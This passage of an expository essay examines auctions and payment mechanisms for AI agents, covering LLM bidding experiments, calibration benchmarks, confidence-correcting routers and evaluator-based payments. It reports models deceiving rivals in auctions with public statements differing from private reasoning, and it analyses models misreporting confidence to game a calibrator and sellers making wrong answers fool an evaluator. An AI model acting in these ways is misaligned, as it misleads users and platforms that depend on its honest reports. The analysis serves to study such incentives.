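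D3C improved results for every agent, and for the group as a whole, in a prisoner's dilemma, a traffic network with Braess's paradox and several more complex environments. However, it strictly guarantees only that sharing losses leaves their total unchanged. The bound covers one small learning step, so reducing it doesn't guarantee a good equilibrium in the whole game. The agents also need accurate information about each other's losses, which a common owner can provide but competing firms might lie about.

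### Language models told to maximize profit

A language model told to maximize profit may not do it well. Shah, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (2025), using GPT-4 models in more than 1,000 auctions. They ran five basic experiments for each type of auction. In each experiment, three models bid for a prize over 15 rounds, and every round each model received a new private value between $0 and $99. The prompt told the models to maximize long-run profit. Each model wrote a plan before bidding, and after each round it saw all the bids and could revise its approach.

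In second-price auctions, 21.8% of bids equaled the model's value, while 65.8% were below it and 12.4% above it. People make mistakes about as often, but they usually bid too high. In a 1993 laboratory study that Shah and colleagues use for comparison, 27% of bids equaled the bidder's value and 67% were above it.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the low bids show an aversion to losses. This is doubtful because an honest bid in a second-price auction can never lose money. The models may have misunderstood the rule or applied habits from first-price auctions. Some of the models' plans also included random bids to gather information or confuse rivals. In first-price auctions, the models tended to bid more than the equilibrium amount, which is two-thirds of the bidder's value. Risk aversion is a plausible explanation for this, since a higher bid makes winning more likely but reduces the profit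 from it.

Models did much better in a clock auction, where the price rises steadily and bidders drop out until one remains. Dropping out at one's value is equivalent to bidding honestly in a second-price auction, but the reasoning is easier. If the price is 0.50 and A's value is 0.90, leaving earns nothing, and staying until the price reaches 0.90 can't lose money. The economist Shengwu Li calls such a mechanism obviously strategy-proof, because at any point where an agent could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

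Shah and colleagues compared clock auctions with sealed second-price auctions, using values that were correlated across bidders. In two versions of the clock auction, 70% and 77% of the losing models dropped out within a dollar of their value, while only 18.7% of sealed second-price bids exactly equalled the bidder's value. The looser standard for clock auctions exaggerates the difference, but the average gap between bid and value also fell, from $6.26 to $1.83.

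Models also bid more accurately when the prompt explained what they could gain by changing their bids, or reminded them that the goal was profit. Changing the language or currency made little difference. False advice to bid half their value made them bid worse, although they tried other strategies when the advice failed.

More capable models may make fewer of these mistakes. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested two open Meta models in a VCG auction for one item, which is a second-price auction. They ran 30 trials per model with three bidders, whose values in their main example are 40, 65 and 90. The bidder with the highest value bid exactly that value in all 30 trials with llama-4-scout-17b, but in only one with llama-3.1-8b-instant, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

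With both models, the item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so checking only who won would have missed the difference between them. This was an easy test, because with those values any bid above 65 wins against honest rivals. If the second-highest value had been 80, a bid of 75 would have lost to an honest rival. All the models in these two studies are several generations old, so the exact error rates probably don't apply to current ones.

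Models can also lose money when the prize is worth the same unknown amount to everyone. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse. The curse was worse for the GPT-4 bidders as the number of bidders rose from two to six. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* found the same problem in ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents with high estimates, although feedback from earlier auctions reduced it. It also found that equilibrium bidding may not be the best response to these aggressive opponents.

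Other behavior looks more strategic. *Do Language Models Deceive?* put several frontier models into art auctions without instructions to deceive and found deception in 44% of competitive interactions. The models' descriptions of their tactics included false disinterest and misdirection, and their public statements differed from their private reasoning. In a second-price auction with private values, such tactics don't help against rivals who bid honestly, because nothing a model says can change an honest bid. They may work against rivals that learn from past behavior or are unsure what an item is worth.

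### Preferences inside a model

The mechanisms described so far require a number for each possible outcome. A language model that writes advertisements doesn't contain such numbers. It assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word), and its preferences about the finished text are only implicit in them. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues designed an auction for such models in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*. Each advertiser provides a model and a single bid, and the auction combines the models' probabilities to write one text.

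With bids b₁ and b₂, let λ = b₁/(b₁ + b₂). The linear rule gives each token the probability λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for it. The log-linear rule uses p₁^λ × p₂^(1−λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Dütting and colleagues assume only that some changes are clearly improvements for an advertiser, for example when every token's probability moves closer to the advertiser's preferred distribution. Nobody has to know how much the advertiser values each distribution. They require that, within an auction, an advertiser pays more if and only if its bid brings the result closer to its preferred distribution. They also require that if one of its bids gives a better result than another against some set of rival bids, it does so against every set.

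These requirements are equivalent to a monotonicity condition, under which a higher bid always moves the result towards the bidder's preferred distribution. The linear rule satisfies it, but the log-linear rule does not. Suppose there are three possible tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Second model | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Linear rule, equal bids | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
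| Log-linear rule, equal bids | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Both models have a target probability of 0.50 for token 1. If the first advertiser raises its bid from zero to match the second's, the log-linear rule raises the token's probability to 0.78, which is above the target for both models.

Monotonicity also makes second-price payments possible. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the first advertiser's model gives the first token a probability of 0.80 while the second advertiser's model gives it 0.40. If both advertisers bid 1, the linear rule gives that token a probability of 0.60. The auction can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and choose the first token if the number is below 0.60. If the draw is 0.50, the first advertiser gets its favored token and pays 1/3, because with any lower bid the other token would have been chosen. If the draw is 0.30, the first token would have appeared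 whatever the first advertiser bid, so that advertiser pays nothing.

Dütting and colleagues demonstrated both rules with a version of Google's Bard model, prompted to advertise either a fictional airline or a fictional resort. As λ fell from 1 to 0, the text shifted from advertising the airline to advertising the resort. At the values of λ they show, the linear rule produced joint advertisements between 0.4 and 0.75, and the log-linear rule only at 0.45 and 0.5.

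The auction gives advertisers good incentives for their bids, but it takes their models as given. In the two-token example, the first advertiser could submit a more extreme model that always chooses the first token. With equal bids, that token's probability would rise from 0.60 to 0.70, closer to the advertiser's true preference of 0.80. Dütting and colleagues consider such manipulation impractical because it is hard to predict how changing one token's probability will affect a whole text. It may become practical for advertisers who can train models specifically to win these auctions.

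### Does VCG fail when values depend on the prompt?

A language model may prefer different outcomes under different prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), argues that this breaks VCG. Its theorem states that there is always some assignment of prompts for which truthful reporting isn't a dominant strategy. If this were right, VCG's usual guarantee would fail even for a model that bids perfectly.

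The proof compares an agent's profit from reporting its valuation under its actual prompt with its profit from reporting the valuation it would have had under a different prompt. Guo calculates both profits using the actual valuation, which is the correct way to test truthfulness. But with profit calculated this way, the theorem can't be true of VCG, because the standard proof that VCG is truthful works for any fixed valuation, whatever its source.

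The mistake is a reversed sign in the payment rule. VCG charges an agent for the loss it causes the others, while Guo's formula pays the agent that amount. For example, suppose a platform must choose between outcomes X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A's value under its actual prompt | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A's value under the other prompt | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Total value to the others | 0.60 | 0.30 |

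An honest report leads to X, while a report based on the other prompt leads to Y. A's payment and profit are then:

| A's report | Outcome | Guo's charge | Profit | VCG charge | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prompt | X | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Other prompt | Y | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

Lying pays only under the reversed rule.

Prompts can still cause problems for VCG. Suppose the first row of the table shows what A's owner wants, but a badly written prompt gives the model the values in the second row. The model reports those values honestly, the platform chooses Y, and the owner makes a profit of 0 instead of 0.50. VCG gives the owner a good reason to fix the prompt. It can't help if the wording of the auction itself changes the model's preferences, because the model then has no fixed value to report, and it isn't clear whose welfare the platform should maximize.

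Guo's measurements suggest that such reversals are uncommon. Guo estimates that, in a set of strategic games, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B departed from the best strategy between 12.7% and 22% of the time, even when finding it required looking only two steps ahead. Changes of preference caused by the prompt accounted for only 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points of this, and ordinary mistakes accounted for the rest. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms for language models, and the clock-auction experiments support that advice, although the theorem behind it is wrong.

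## Agents that do not know their own value

A model that bids for a prompt can only estimate what the prompt is worth to it. If it wins a second-price auction at price p, its expected profit is its expected value minus p. Bidding that expected value is therefore a dominant strategy for a risk-neutral model, by the earlier proof.

This makes the bid match the model's belief, but nothing in the auction makes the belief correct. The price depends on rival bids, and the platform never compares a bid with the quality of the resulting answer, as it could if it tied payments to results. Overconfidence costs a model money. In the earlier example, B reported 0.95 and paid 0.90 for a prompt worth 0.80, so an owner who tracked B's profits would have a reason to correct it. Underconfidence leaves weaker evidence of the error, because the model loses prompts it should have won and no one sees how well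 it would have answered them.

### The largest possible loss

Suppose every report is within e of the agent's true value, and the highest report wins. Then:

winner's value ≥ winner's report − e ≥ best agent's report − e ≥ best agent's value − 2e

The middle step holds because the winner made the highest report. Welfare is therefore within 2e of the optimum. The loss can equal 2e. For example, if e is 0.05, A may report 0.85 for a value of 0.90 while B reports 0.85 for a value of 0.80. If the tie goes to B, welfare is 0.10 below the optimum.

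In *Knightian Analysis of the Vickrey Mechanism*, Chiesa, Micali and Zhu (2014) prove the same bound for agents that know only a range of width e containing their value. With m identical items, the loss is at most 2me. They also show that no mechanism with a finite number of possible reports can guarantee a loss much below 2me(1 − 1/n) with n agents, so no such mechanism can improve much on the 2me bound when there are many bidders.

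The welfare guarantee of a second-price auction falls quickly as agents become less certain of their own values. In *Knightian Auctions* (Chiesa, Micali and Zhu, 2011), each agent knows its value only to within a fraction δ of some midpoint, and the auction guarantees about ((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))² of the optimal welfare. That is 67% when δ is 10%, and 11% when δ is 50%. In the worst case, the winner bids the top of its range but its true value is at the bottom, while the agent with the highest value bids the bottom of its range and its true value is at the top.

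An agent that knows only a range for its value, without probabilities, also has no dominant strategy. If A's value could be anywhere between 0.80 and 0.90 and the highest rival bid is 0.85, winning could bring a gain or a loss. Letting agents report the whole range doesn't solve this. Suppose two ranges that A could report both contain the values x and y. For honesty to be dominant, each report must be best for A whichever value in its range is the true one, so the two reports must earn the same expected profit at x and the same expected profit at y. For each report, expected profit is the chance of winning times A's value, minus the expected payment, so it is a straight line when plotted against A's value. Two straight lines that agree at two points are identical, so both reports must give A the same chance of winning and the same expected payment.

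A chain of overlapping ranges (0 to 2, 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and so on) extends this to reports that do not overlap. Chiesa and colleagues conclude that a dominant-strategy mechanism can do little better here than pick a winner at random. An agent avoids the problem if it can put a single probability distribution on its value and bid the average. Language models usually give a single probability when asked, though it may be inaccurate.

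### Why unbiased estimates still mislead

An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero. This isn't enough in an auction, because the auction selects for high errors. Suppose several models all have a value of 0.80 for a prompt, and each bids an estimate with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation s. The average errors in the two highest bids are:

| Number of models | Highest bid | Second-highest bid |
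|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | −0.56s |
| 3 | 0.85s | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 0.50s |
| 10 | 1.54s | 1.00s |

With ten models and s = 0.05, the winner's estimate averages 0.877 and its payment averages 0.85, so it loses an average of 0.05 per prompt. No welfare is lost because the models are equally good, but the platform's revenue comes partly from the winners' mistakes. The winner overpays on average whenever there are four or more models, and the average overpayment grows with the number of models.

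Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, study this effect in decisions generally. Their example with three equally good options, which EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes, gives the same 0.85. The remedy that Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, recommends is to start from a prior distribution of values, update it with the estimate, and choose by the resulting average, called the posterior mean. If a model's values vary normally around m with standard deviation t, this is:

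posterior mean = m + t²/(t² + s²) × (estimate − m)

In the example, the values don't vary, so t is zero and every model should bid 0.80 whatever its estimate. If t and s are both 0.05, a model should move its estimate halfway back to the average of 0.80, so an estimate of 0.90 becomes a bid of 0.85.

When some models' estimates are noisier than others', the correction can also change which one wins. Suppose A and B have the same prior mean, m = 0.80, and the same prior standard deviation, t = 0.05. A estimates its value at 0.90 with noise of standard deviation s = 0.10, and B estimates its value at 0.87 with s = 0.025. Their posterior means are 0.82 for A and about 0.86 for B, so B should win even though A's estimate is higher.

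With private values, there is no selection effect. A learns nothing about its own value from a rival's estimate, so outbidding everyone gives it no reason to lower its posterior mean. The winner's expected value equals its bid, and the price is no higher than that. The model with the highest posterior mean also has the highest expected value given everything the models know. The argument fails if the models are estimating a common quantity, because winning is then evidence that the quantity is lower than the winner estimated.

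For a probability of success, the posterior mean is a calibrated estimate. To bid usefully, a model must also distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it won't. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and estimates 80% for every task is perfectly calibrated, but its bids don't help the market choose which tasks to give it.

### MarketBench

Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, tested whether language models know enough about themselves to bid. They used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Six models each read a task and stated their chance of completing it in one attempt and the number of tokens they would need. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these forecasts with actual runs:

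| Model | Average stated confidence | Pass rate | Estimated tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

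The pass rates are within about five points of each other, while the stated confidence varies by more than 30. An auction based on these numbers would mostly reward confidence. Only the two Claude models forecast better than someone who gave the average pass rate for every task.

Some of the error may come from the question the models were asked. In the actual runs, models could run tests and revise their work over many turns. A model that assumed it would write a single patch without feedback would predict lower token use and a higher failure rate.

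Fradkin and Krishnan then turned each forecast into a bid. A model receives its payment only if it succeeds, pays a $2 penalty if it fails, and pays for its tokens in either case. If p is its stated chance of success, it breaks even at a payment of:

bid = (token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p

Each auction had one model and a random reserve price between $0 and $1. If the bid was below the reserve price, the model got the task and would receive the reserve price if it succeeded. The bid doesn't affect the payment, so bidding the break-even amount is the best strategy for a model that believes its forecast.

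Small errors in confidence matter a lot under this formula. Ignoring token costs, a model must be more than two-thirds confident to bid below $1. At its average confidence of 63.2%, GPT-5.2 would bid $1.16 and never win. At 92.9%, Gemini would bid $0.15 and win about 85% of the time. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of auctions and Gemini won 84.6%, although they had the same pass rate.

GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 for an oracle that knows exactly which tasks GPT-5.2 can solve. Closing most of this gap would require knowledge of individual tasks, but GPT-5.2 could have closed part of it by stating its true pass rate of 80.6% every time. It would then have bid $0.48 and earned about $0.11 per task before token costs.

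Gemini had the highest reported profit, $0.303 per task, but this is hard to reconcile with the $2 penalty. It failed 19.4% of the tasks. If it was about as confident on those as on the rest, penalties would have cost it about $0.33 per task and left a profit of roughly $0.05. The reported profit may not reflect the full penalties.

### What a model's own record can fix

Fradkin and Krishnan repeated the test with a short summary of each model's record at the top of the prompt. The summary listed the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average stated confidence and how much it usually underestimated its token use. If there was enough data, the summary also included the model's record on tasks from the same project.

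Average confidence rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the average pass rate of 79.0%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), improved from 0.1835 to 0.1693. The average gap between confidence and success rate, called the expected calibration error, fell from 0.1065 to 0.0616. Token estimates improved slightly but were still far too low.

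Profit did not improve, averaging $0.085 per task before the change and $0.082 after it. This may be because the summary corrected the models' general level of confidence, but they still couldn't tell well enough which tasks they would fail. Stating 79% for every task would have given a Brier score of about 0.166, slightly better than the models achieved even with their records.

In a live test on 50 of the tasks, the six models submitted prices and success probabilities, and the platform assigned each task using a score that combined them. If the first model failed, a different one tried. This market solved 29 tasks, while GPT-5.2 alone solved 24 with two attempts per task. A rerun of the same market solved only 23, partly because Gemini bid aggressively and won more tasks than its performance justified. When another model assigned the tasks directly, the group solved 27, and when bidders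 saw their own records, the market solved 28. Because two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, none of these comparisons shows that bidding helped or hurt.

### Good decisions from bad beliefs

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models series of nine contracts to write Python functions. A model earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for incorrect code, and could decline any contract. It saw its earlier results in the series. Each task had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve, so a model that accepted every contract would earn zero on average. A model with perfect self-knowledge would accept only the tasks it could solve and earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

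All the models stayed overconfident, even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made about zero profit. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved most, mainly by accepting fewer contracts, while their ability to tell solvable from unsolvable tasks barely changed.

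However, the models' decisions were sensible given their stated probabilities. Each model accepted contracts above a fairly consistent confidence threshold and declined those below it, with some risk aversion. Their poor results came from inaccurate probability estimates, which a truthful auction can't correct.

More information about a task didn't reliably help models predict their own success either. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for their chance of success after every step of 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues had to turn this reasoning off because a model could otherwise solve the task before stating its confidence.

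Agents can remain overconfident even after they finish a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent judged that it had succeeded 77% of the time, when it had actually succeeded 22% of the time. Asking agents to look for bugs in their work reduced the error but did not remove it.

The direction of the error varies between models. The GPT models in MarketBench were underconfident, so correcting every model's confidence downwards would have made the GPT models' bids worse.

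### Newer models

Later models still misjudge their costs. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three models how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them in separate runs:

| Model | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | factor of 2.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | factor of 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | factor of 3.8 |

If A's running cost is 0.05 but it forecasts 0.15, it values the prompt at 0.80 instead of 0.90, which is no more than B does. A platform could easily correct part of such an error. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were on average about three times too high for both short and long tasks, so the platform could divide them by three, but the errors on individual tasks would remain.

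These models overestimated their time, whereas the MarketBench models underestimated their tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) also found that models consistently underestimate the tokens they need for coding. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on predicting the cost of a task as on doing it. A market that requires a careful forecast from every model adds this cost even for the models that do not win the task.

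Agents can get better at forecasting success, but the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of task. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) improved GPT-5.5's judgments of which command-line tasks were feasible by changing the software around the model. The gain was clear on related tasks, but on independent ones it could have been due to chance.

Training may improve an agent's confidence estimates more than prompting does. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the outcomes of its own attempts. On held-out tasks from a simulated online shop, the untrained model gave a successful case higher confidence than a failed one only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Training raised this to 80% and cut the expected calibration error from 0.452 to 0.146. The summaries in MarketBench did not improve both calibration and the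 ability to tell successes from failures, as training did here.

### Correcting the bids

A platform can also correct the reports itself. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, describe a system that does this when it divides a question among several models:

1. A planning model splits the question into steps, unless the dataset already provides them.

2. Each candidate model states its confidence, from 0 to 1, that it can do a given step.

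3. A calibrator corrects this number. Zhou and colleagues fitted it on public benchmarks with known answers, using separate corrections for different groups of similar tasks.

4. If the system can check results, for instance by running tests, a second calibrator keeps adjusting the correction as results come in.

5. The system calculates a bid for each model and gives the step to the highest one:

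   bid = confidence^γ − β × cost

Here cost combines price and speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, makes differences between high confidences count for less, and β sets the weight given to cost. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, raising β from 0.001 to 0.5 increased the cheaper model's share of the work from 21.5% to 78.5% and reduced accuracy from 55.3% to 51.1%.

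The correction made a large difference. Before it, Grok 4.1's expected calibration error was 0.222; afterwards it was 0.023. Zhou and colleagues compared a single model with the auction on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
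| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (questions on papers, strict score) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five datasets when it used raw confidence, but better on all five when it used corrected confidence. The improvement over a single model was clearest on SPIQA, where one model was better at finding the relevant figure and the other at reasoning about it.

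Some of the other gains are weaker evidence for the auction. The gain on AIME is about one problem out of 30. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised accuracy to 70.0% without an auction, and the final 71.9% relied on telling the second calibrator which answers were correct. Without that feedback, the score was 70.7%.

Agora's rule gives models no incentive to report truthfully. The winner pays nothing, so a model that maximized its chance of winning would report whatever number produced the highest bid, usually 1. The calibrator limits the damage only if it is fitted to such reports. It would then replace every report of 1 with the model's average success rate, which removes the advantage of exaggerating but also the information about individual tasks. A model that reported honestly while the system fitted the calibrator, and exaggerated afterwards, would gain until the system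 detected the change.

Adding second-price payments would not fully solve this. If the correction were fixed and always turned a higher report into a higher bid, Myerson's lemma would give payments that make truthful reporting optimal. But when the correction depends on past results, a report also affects later auctions. A model could understate its confidence for a while, succeed more often than it reported, and so cause the calibrator to raise its future bids.

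This matters little in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, because the models gain nothing by winning and are only asked how confident they are. Agora is best understood as a way for one owner to route work among models. If competing firms supplied the models, the same rule would reward those firms for training their models to exaggerate their confidence.

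## Paying agents on results

If a model isn't penalized for exaggerating, as in Agora, it should claim a 100% chance of success. In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) point out that paying a fixed fee only for successful work doesn't fix this. A model with no running costs loses nothing by failing, so it should still claim 100%.

VCG payments don't help in their usual form. The benefit of a success goes to the platform, so VCG would credit the winner with the platform's expected benefit. The platform can only calculate this from the winner's own report, so the winner could raise its payment by claiming a 100% chance of success.

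### Settling after the work is done

Porter and colleagues replace the reported probability in the payment with the actual result. If a success is worth V to the platform, the mechanism works as follows:

1. Each agent reports its chance of success and its cost.

2. The platform calculates each agent's surplus, which is V × chance of success − cost. The agent with the highest surplus gets the task, unless no surplus is positive.

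3. The winner attempts the task.

4. The platform pays the winner V × result − the runner-up's surplus. The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a negative runner-up surplus counts as zero.

Suppose V is 1 and two models bid:

| Model | Chance of success | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

A wins. If it succeeds, the platform pays it 0.45; if it fails, it pays the platform 0.55. Its expected payment is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35, which leaves an expected profit of 0.15 after its cost.

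The winner's expected profit is always its true surplus minus the runner-up's reported surplus. An agent faces the same choice as a bidder in a second-price auction, with surplus in place of value, so honest reporting is a dominant strategy by the same proof.

The payment also discourages the winner from reducing its effort, a possibility the standard auction model ignores. Suppose A could save 0.10 by computing less, but its chance of success would fall from 0.90 to 0.70. Its expected payment would fall by 0.20, so it does better by making the full effort.

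The platform ends up with 0.55 whether A succeeds or fails, so A bears all the risk. After its cost, A gains 0.25 from a success and loses 0.75 from a failure. If the platform dropped the fine and paid nothing for a failure, B would have a reason to lie. By claiming a 0.90 chance of success, B would report a surplus of 0.85, win the task and receive 0.30 if it succeeded. B succeeds 60% of the time, so its expected profit would be 0.13, compared with nothing if it were honest.

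Porter and colleagues say they don't know how to limit these fines in the basic setting. The fines matter because the mechanism assumes risk-neutral agents. In *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation* (2016), Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings prove that in a much broader class of problems, payment by results makes honesty an equilibrium if and only if agents are risk-neutral. A small developer that couldn't survive a run of failures might do better to understate its model's chances of success.

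A platform that can verify costs afterwards can use a gentler rule. It reimburses the winner's actual cost and gives each agent a small share of the welfare created. With a 10% share, A would receive a bonus of 0.08 after a success and pay 0.02 after a failure. But honesty is guaranteed to be A's best choice only if the other agents are honest too, because A's bonus depends on the platform choosing the right agent.

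Payment by results can also become expensive when tasks are only useful together. In an example from Porter and colleagues, two tasks are worth 3 to the platform if both succeed and nothing otherwise. Each of two agents can do one of them for certain and at no cost. If either agent were missing, the platform would get nothing, so the rule pays each agent 3, and the platform spends 6 on tasks worth 3. Porter and colleagues prove that when tasks can be worth more together than separately, no efficient, dominant-strategy truthful mechanism can protect both the agents and the platform from expected losses.

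### When the winner misjudges itself

Now suppose B estimates its chance of success at 0.90 when it is really 0.60. It honestly reports a surplus of 0.85 and beats A. It expects a profit of 0.90 − 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.15, but its true expected profit is 0.60 − 0.70 − 0.05 = −0.15. Welfare also falls by 0.15, from 0.70 to 0.55. The two losses are equal because B's payment equals the surplus that A would have created.

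This improves on an auction that ignores results, since B's losses now depend directly on how often it fails. But B is penalized for overconfidence only after the task has gone to the wrong model, and its owner needs several results to notice the problem. Six successes in B's first 10 tasks would be fairly strong evidence of overconfidence, because a model with a true success rate of 90% gets 6 or fewer only about 1% of the time.

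The platform has little immediate reason to warn B. The platform's expected gain equals the runner-up's surplus, so it rises from 0.55 when A wins to 0.70 when B wins. This higher gain may not last, since a model that keeps losing money will either correct its reports or leave.

### When the evaluator is noisy too

Porter and colleagues assume that everyone can see whether the task succeeded. For many prompts, the platform has to rely on an automated evaluator that makes mistakes. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, adapt the mechanism to this case. (In a reverse auction, the bidders are sellers competing to do work for a buyer.) They distinguish three probabilities for each seller:

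- p is the chance that its answer really meets the user's need.
- h is the chance that the buyer's evaluator accepts the answer.
- g is the seller's own estimate of h.

The auction then runs almost as before. Each seller reports a probability and a cost, and the buyer scores the seller at V × probability − cost. The seller with the highest positive score answers the prompt. The buyer then checks the answer with an evaluator it committed to before the bidding. It pays the winner V − H if the evaluator accepts the answer and −H if it doesn't, where H is the larger of the runner-up's score and zero. Each seller can keep a reserve with the platform to cover negative payments.

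A seller's dominant strategy is to report a score of V × g − cost. "Truthful" therefore refers to what the seller believes about the evaluator, even if the seller knows that the evaluator misjudges the quality of its answers. Only the score matters, so the reported probability and cost don't each have to be accurate. With V = 1, a seller with a probability of 0.90 and a cost of 0.20 could report 0.80 and 0.10 and get the same result. An honest seller never expects to lose money, but it can lose money on average if its belief is wrong.

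To bound the welfare loss, Chen and colleagues suppose that p = σ(φ). The number φ is higher for an abler model or an easier task, and σ is an increasing curve that turns it into a probability. The evaluator's mistakes and the seller's mistakes both act as errors added to φ. The bound is:

welfare loss ≤ 2VL × (M_post + M_ante)

Here L is the steepest slope of the curve, M_post is the evaluator's root-mean-square error, and M_ante is the largest root-mean-square error any seller makes about the evaluator. The evaluator's error moves h at most L × M_post away from p, and the seller's error moves g at most L × M_ante away from h. Each seller's score is therefore within VL × (M_post + M_ante) of its true surplus. Substituting this for e in the 2e bound from the previous section gives the result.

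The bound is loose when errors are large. In the market that Chen and colleagues simulate, V is 20 and the best seller creates a surplus of 5.25. Their σ is the logistic curve, whose steepest slope is 1/4, so the bound exceeds this surplus once the two errors add up to more than about 0.53. The real loss can be much smaller because the errors can partly cancel, as when the evaluator is too lenient and sellers underestimate its leniency. Errors also matter little for very easy or very hard tasks, where the curve is nearly flat.

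The dominant-strategy result assumes that a seller learns nothing about its own chance of acceptance from its rivals' scores. That assumption is doubtful for models bidding on the same prompt, since low scores from the other models suggest that the prompt is hard. Chen and colleagues show that if this information could change a seller's estimate of that chance by at most δ, the seller could gain at most Vδ by misreporting. With V = 1 and δ = 0.05, the maximum gain is 0.05 per task, a third of A's expected profit in the two-model example.

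In simulations with five sellers, welfare under the mechanism stayed close to the level that sellers with exact knowledge of the evaluator would produce, even as the evaluator became noisier. Welfare fell sharply when sellers ignored the evaluator's distortions.

Chen and colleagues also tested the auction on RouterBench, a dataset of answers and costs for 11 language models. They trained a small neural network for each model to predict which questions it would answer correctly, and another to evaluate the answers. They compared the auction with five existing routers by averaging the best quality available over a range of costs. The auction beat the best of these routers by 3.0 percentage points on MBPP (Python problems) and 1.7 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On the other four benchmarks, the gain was half a point or less. When a language model judged some of the answers instead,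 the auction again lost less welfare than the other routers.

These tests show that the auction can route prompts well when sellers follow the recommended strategy, but not whether sellers would follow it, because the networks simply report their predictions and gain nothing by winning. The platform doesn't need to retrain anything when a new model joins, but every bidder sees the user's prompt, including those that lose.

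### When sellers can fool the evaluator

A seller earns money for answers that the evaluator accepts, whether or not they are good. Suppose the evaluator judges A's answers correctly but accepts 95% of B's, because B has learned to make wrong answers look right. B truthfully reports a score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. It wins and receives 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 on average, for a profit of 0.20.

The outcome is as inefficient as when B was overconfident, but different parties bear the loss:

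| Case | Winner | Winner's expected profit | Platform's expected gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reports and evaluator | A | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B is overconfident | B | −0.15 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| B fools the evaluator | B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Unlike an overconfident B, which loses money and has a reason to change, a B that fools the evaluator profits, so competition and further training would tend to make the problem worse. Better calibration doesn't help, because this B's estimate of its chance of acceptance is already exactly right.

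The platform's expected gain in this auction is H + V × (p − h). It doesn't expect to lose if either the evaluator is at least as strict with the winner as an accurate one would be, or the runner-up's score is high enough to cover the evaluator's leniency. If B's real success rate were only 0.10, neither condition would hold, and the platform would lose 0.15 per task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that providers may optimize for the evaluator instead of the user's needs, but their mechanism doesn't prevent this.

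### Learning quality while the auctions run

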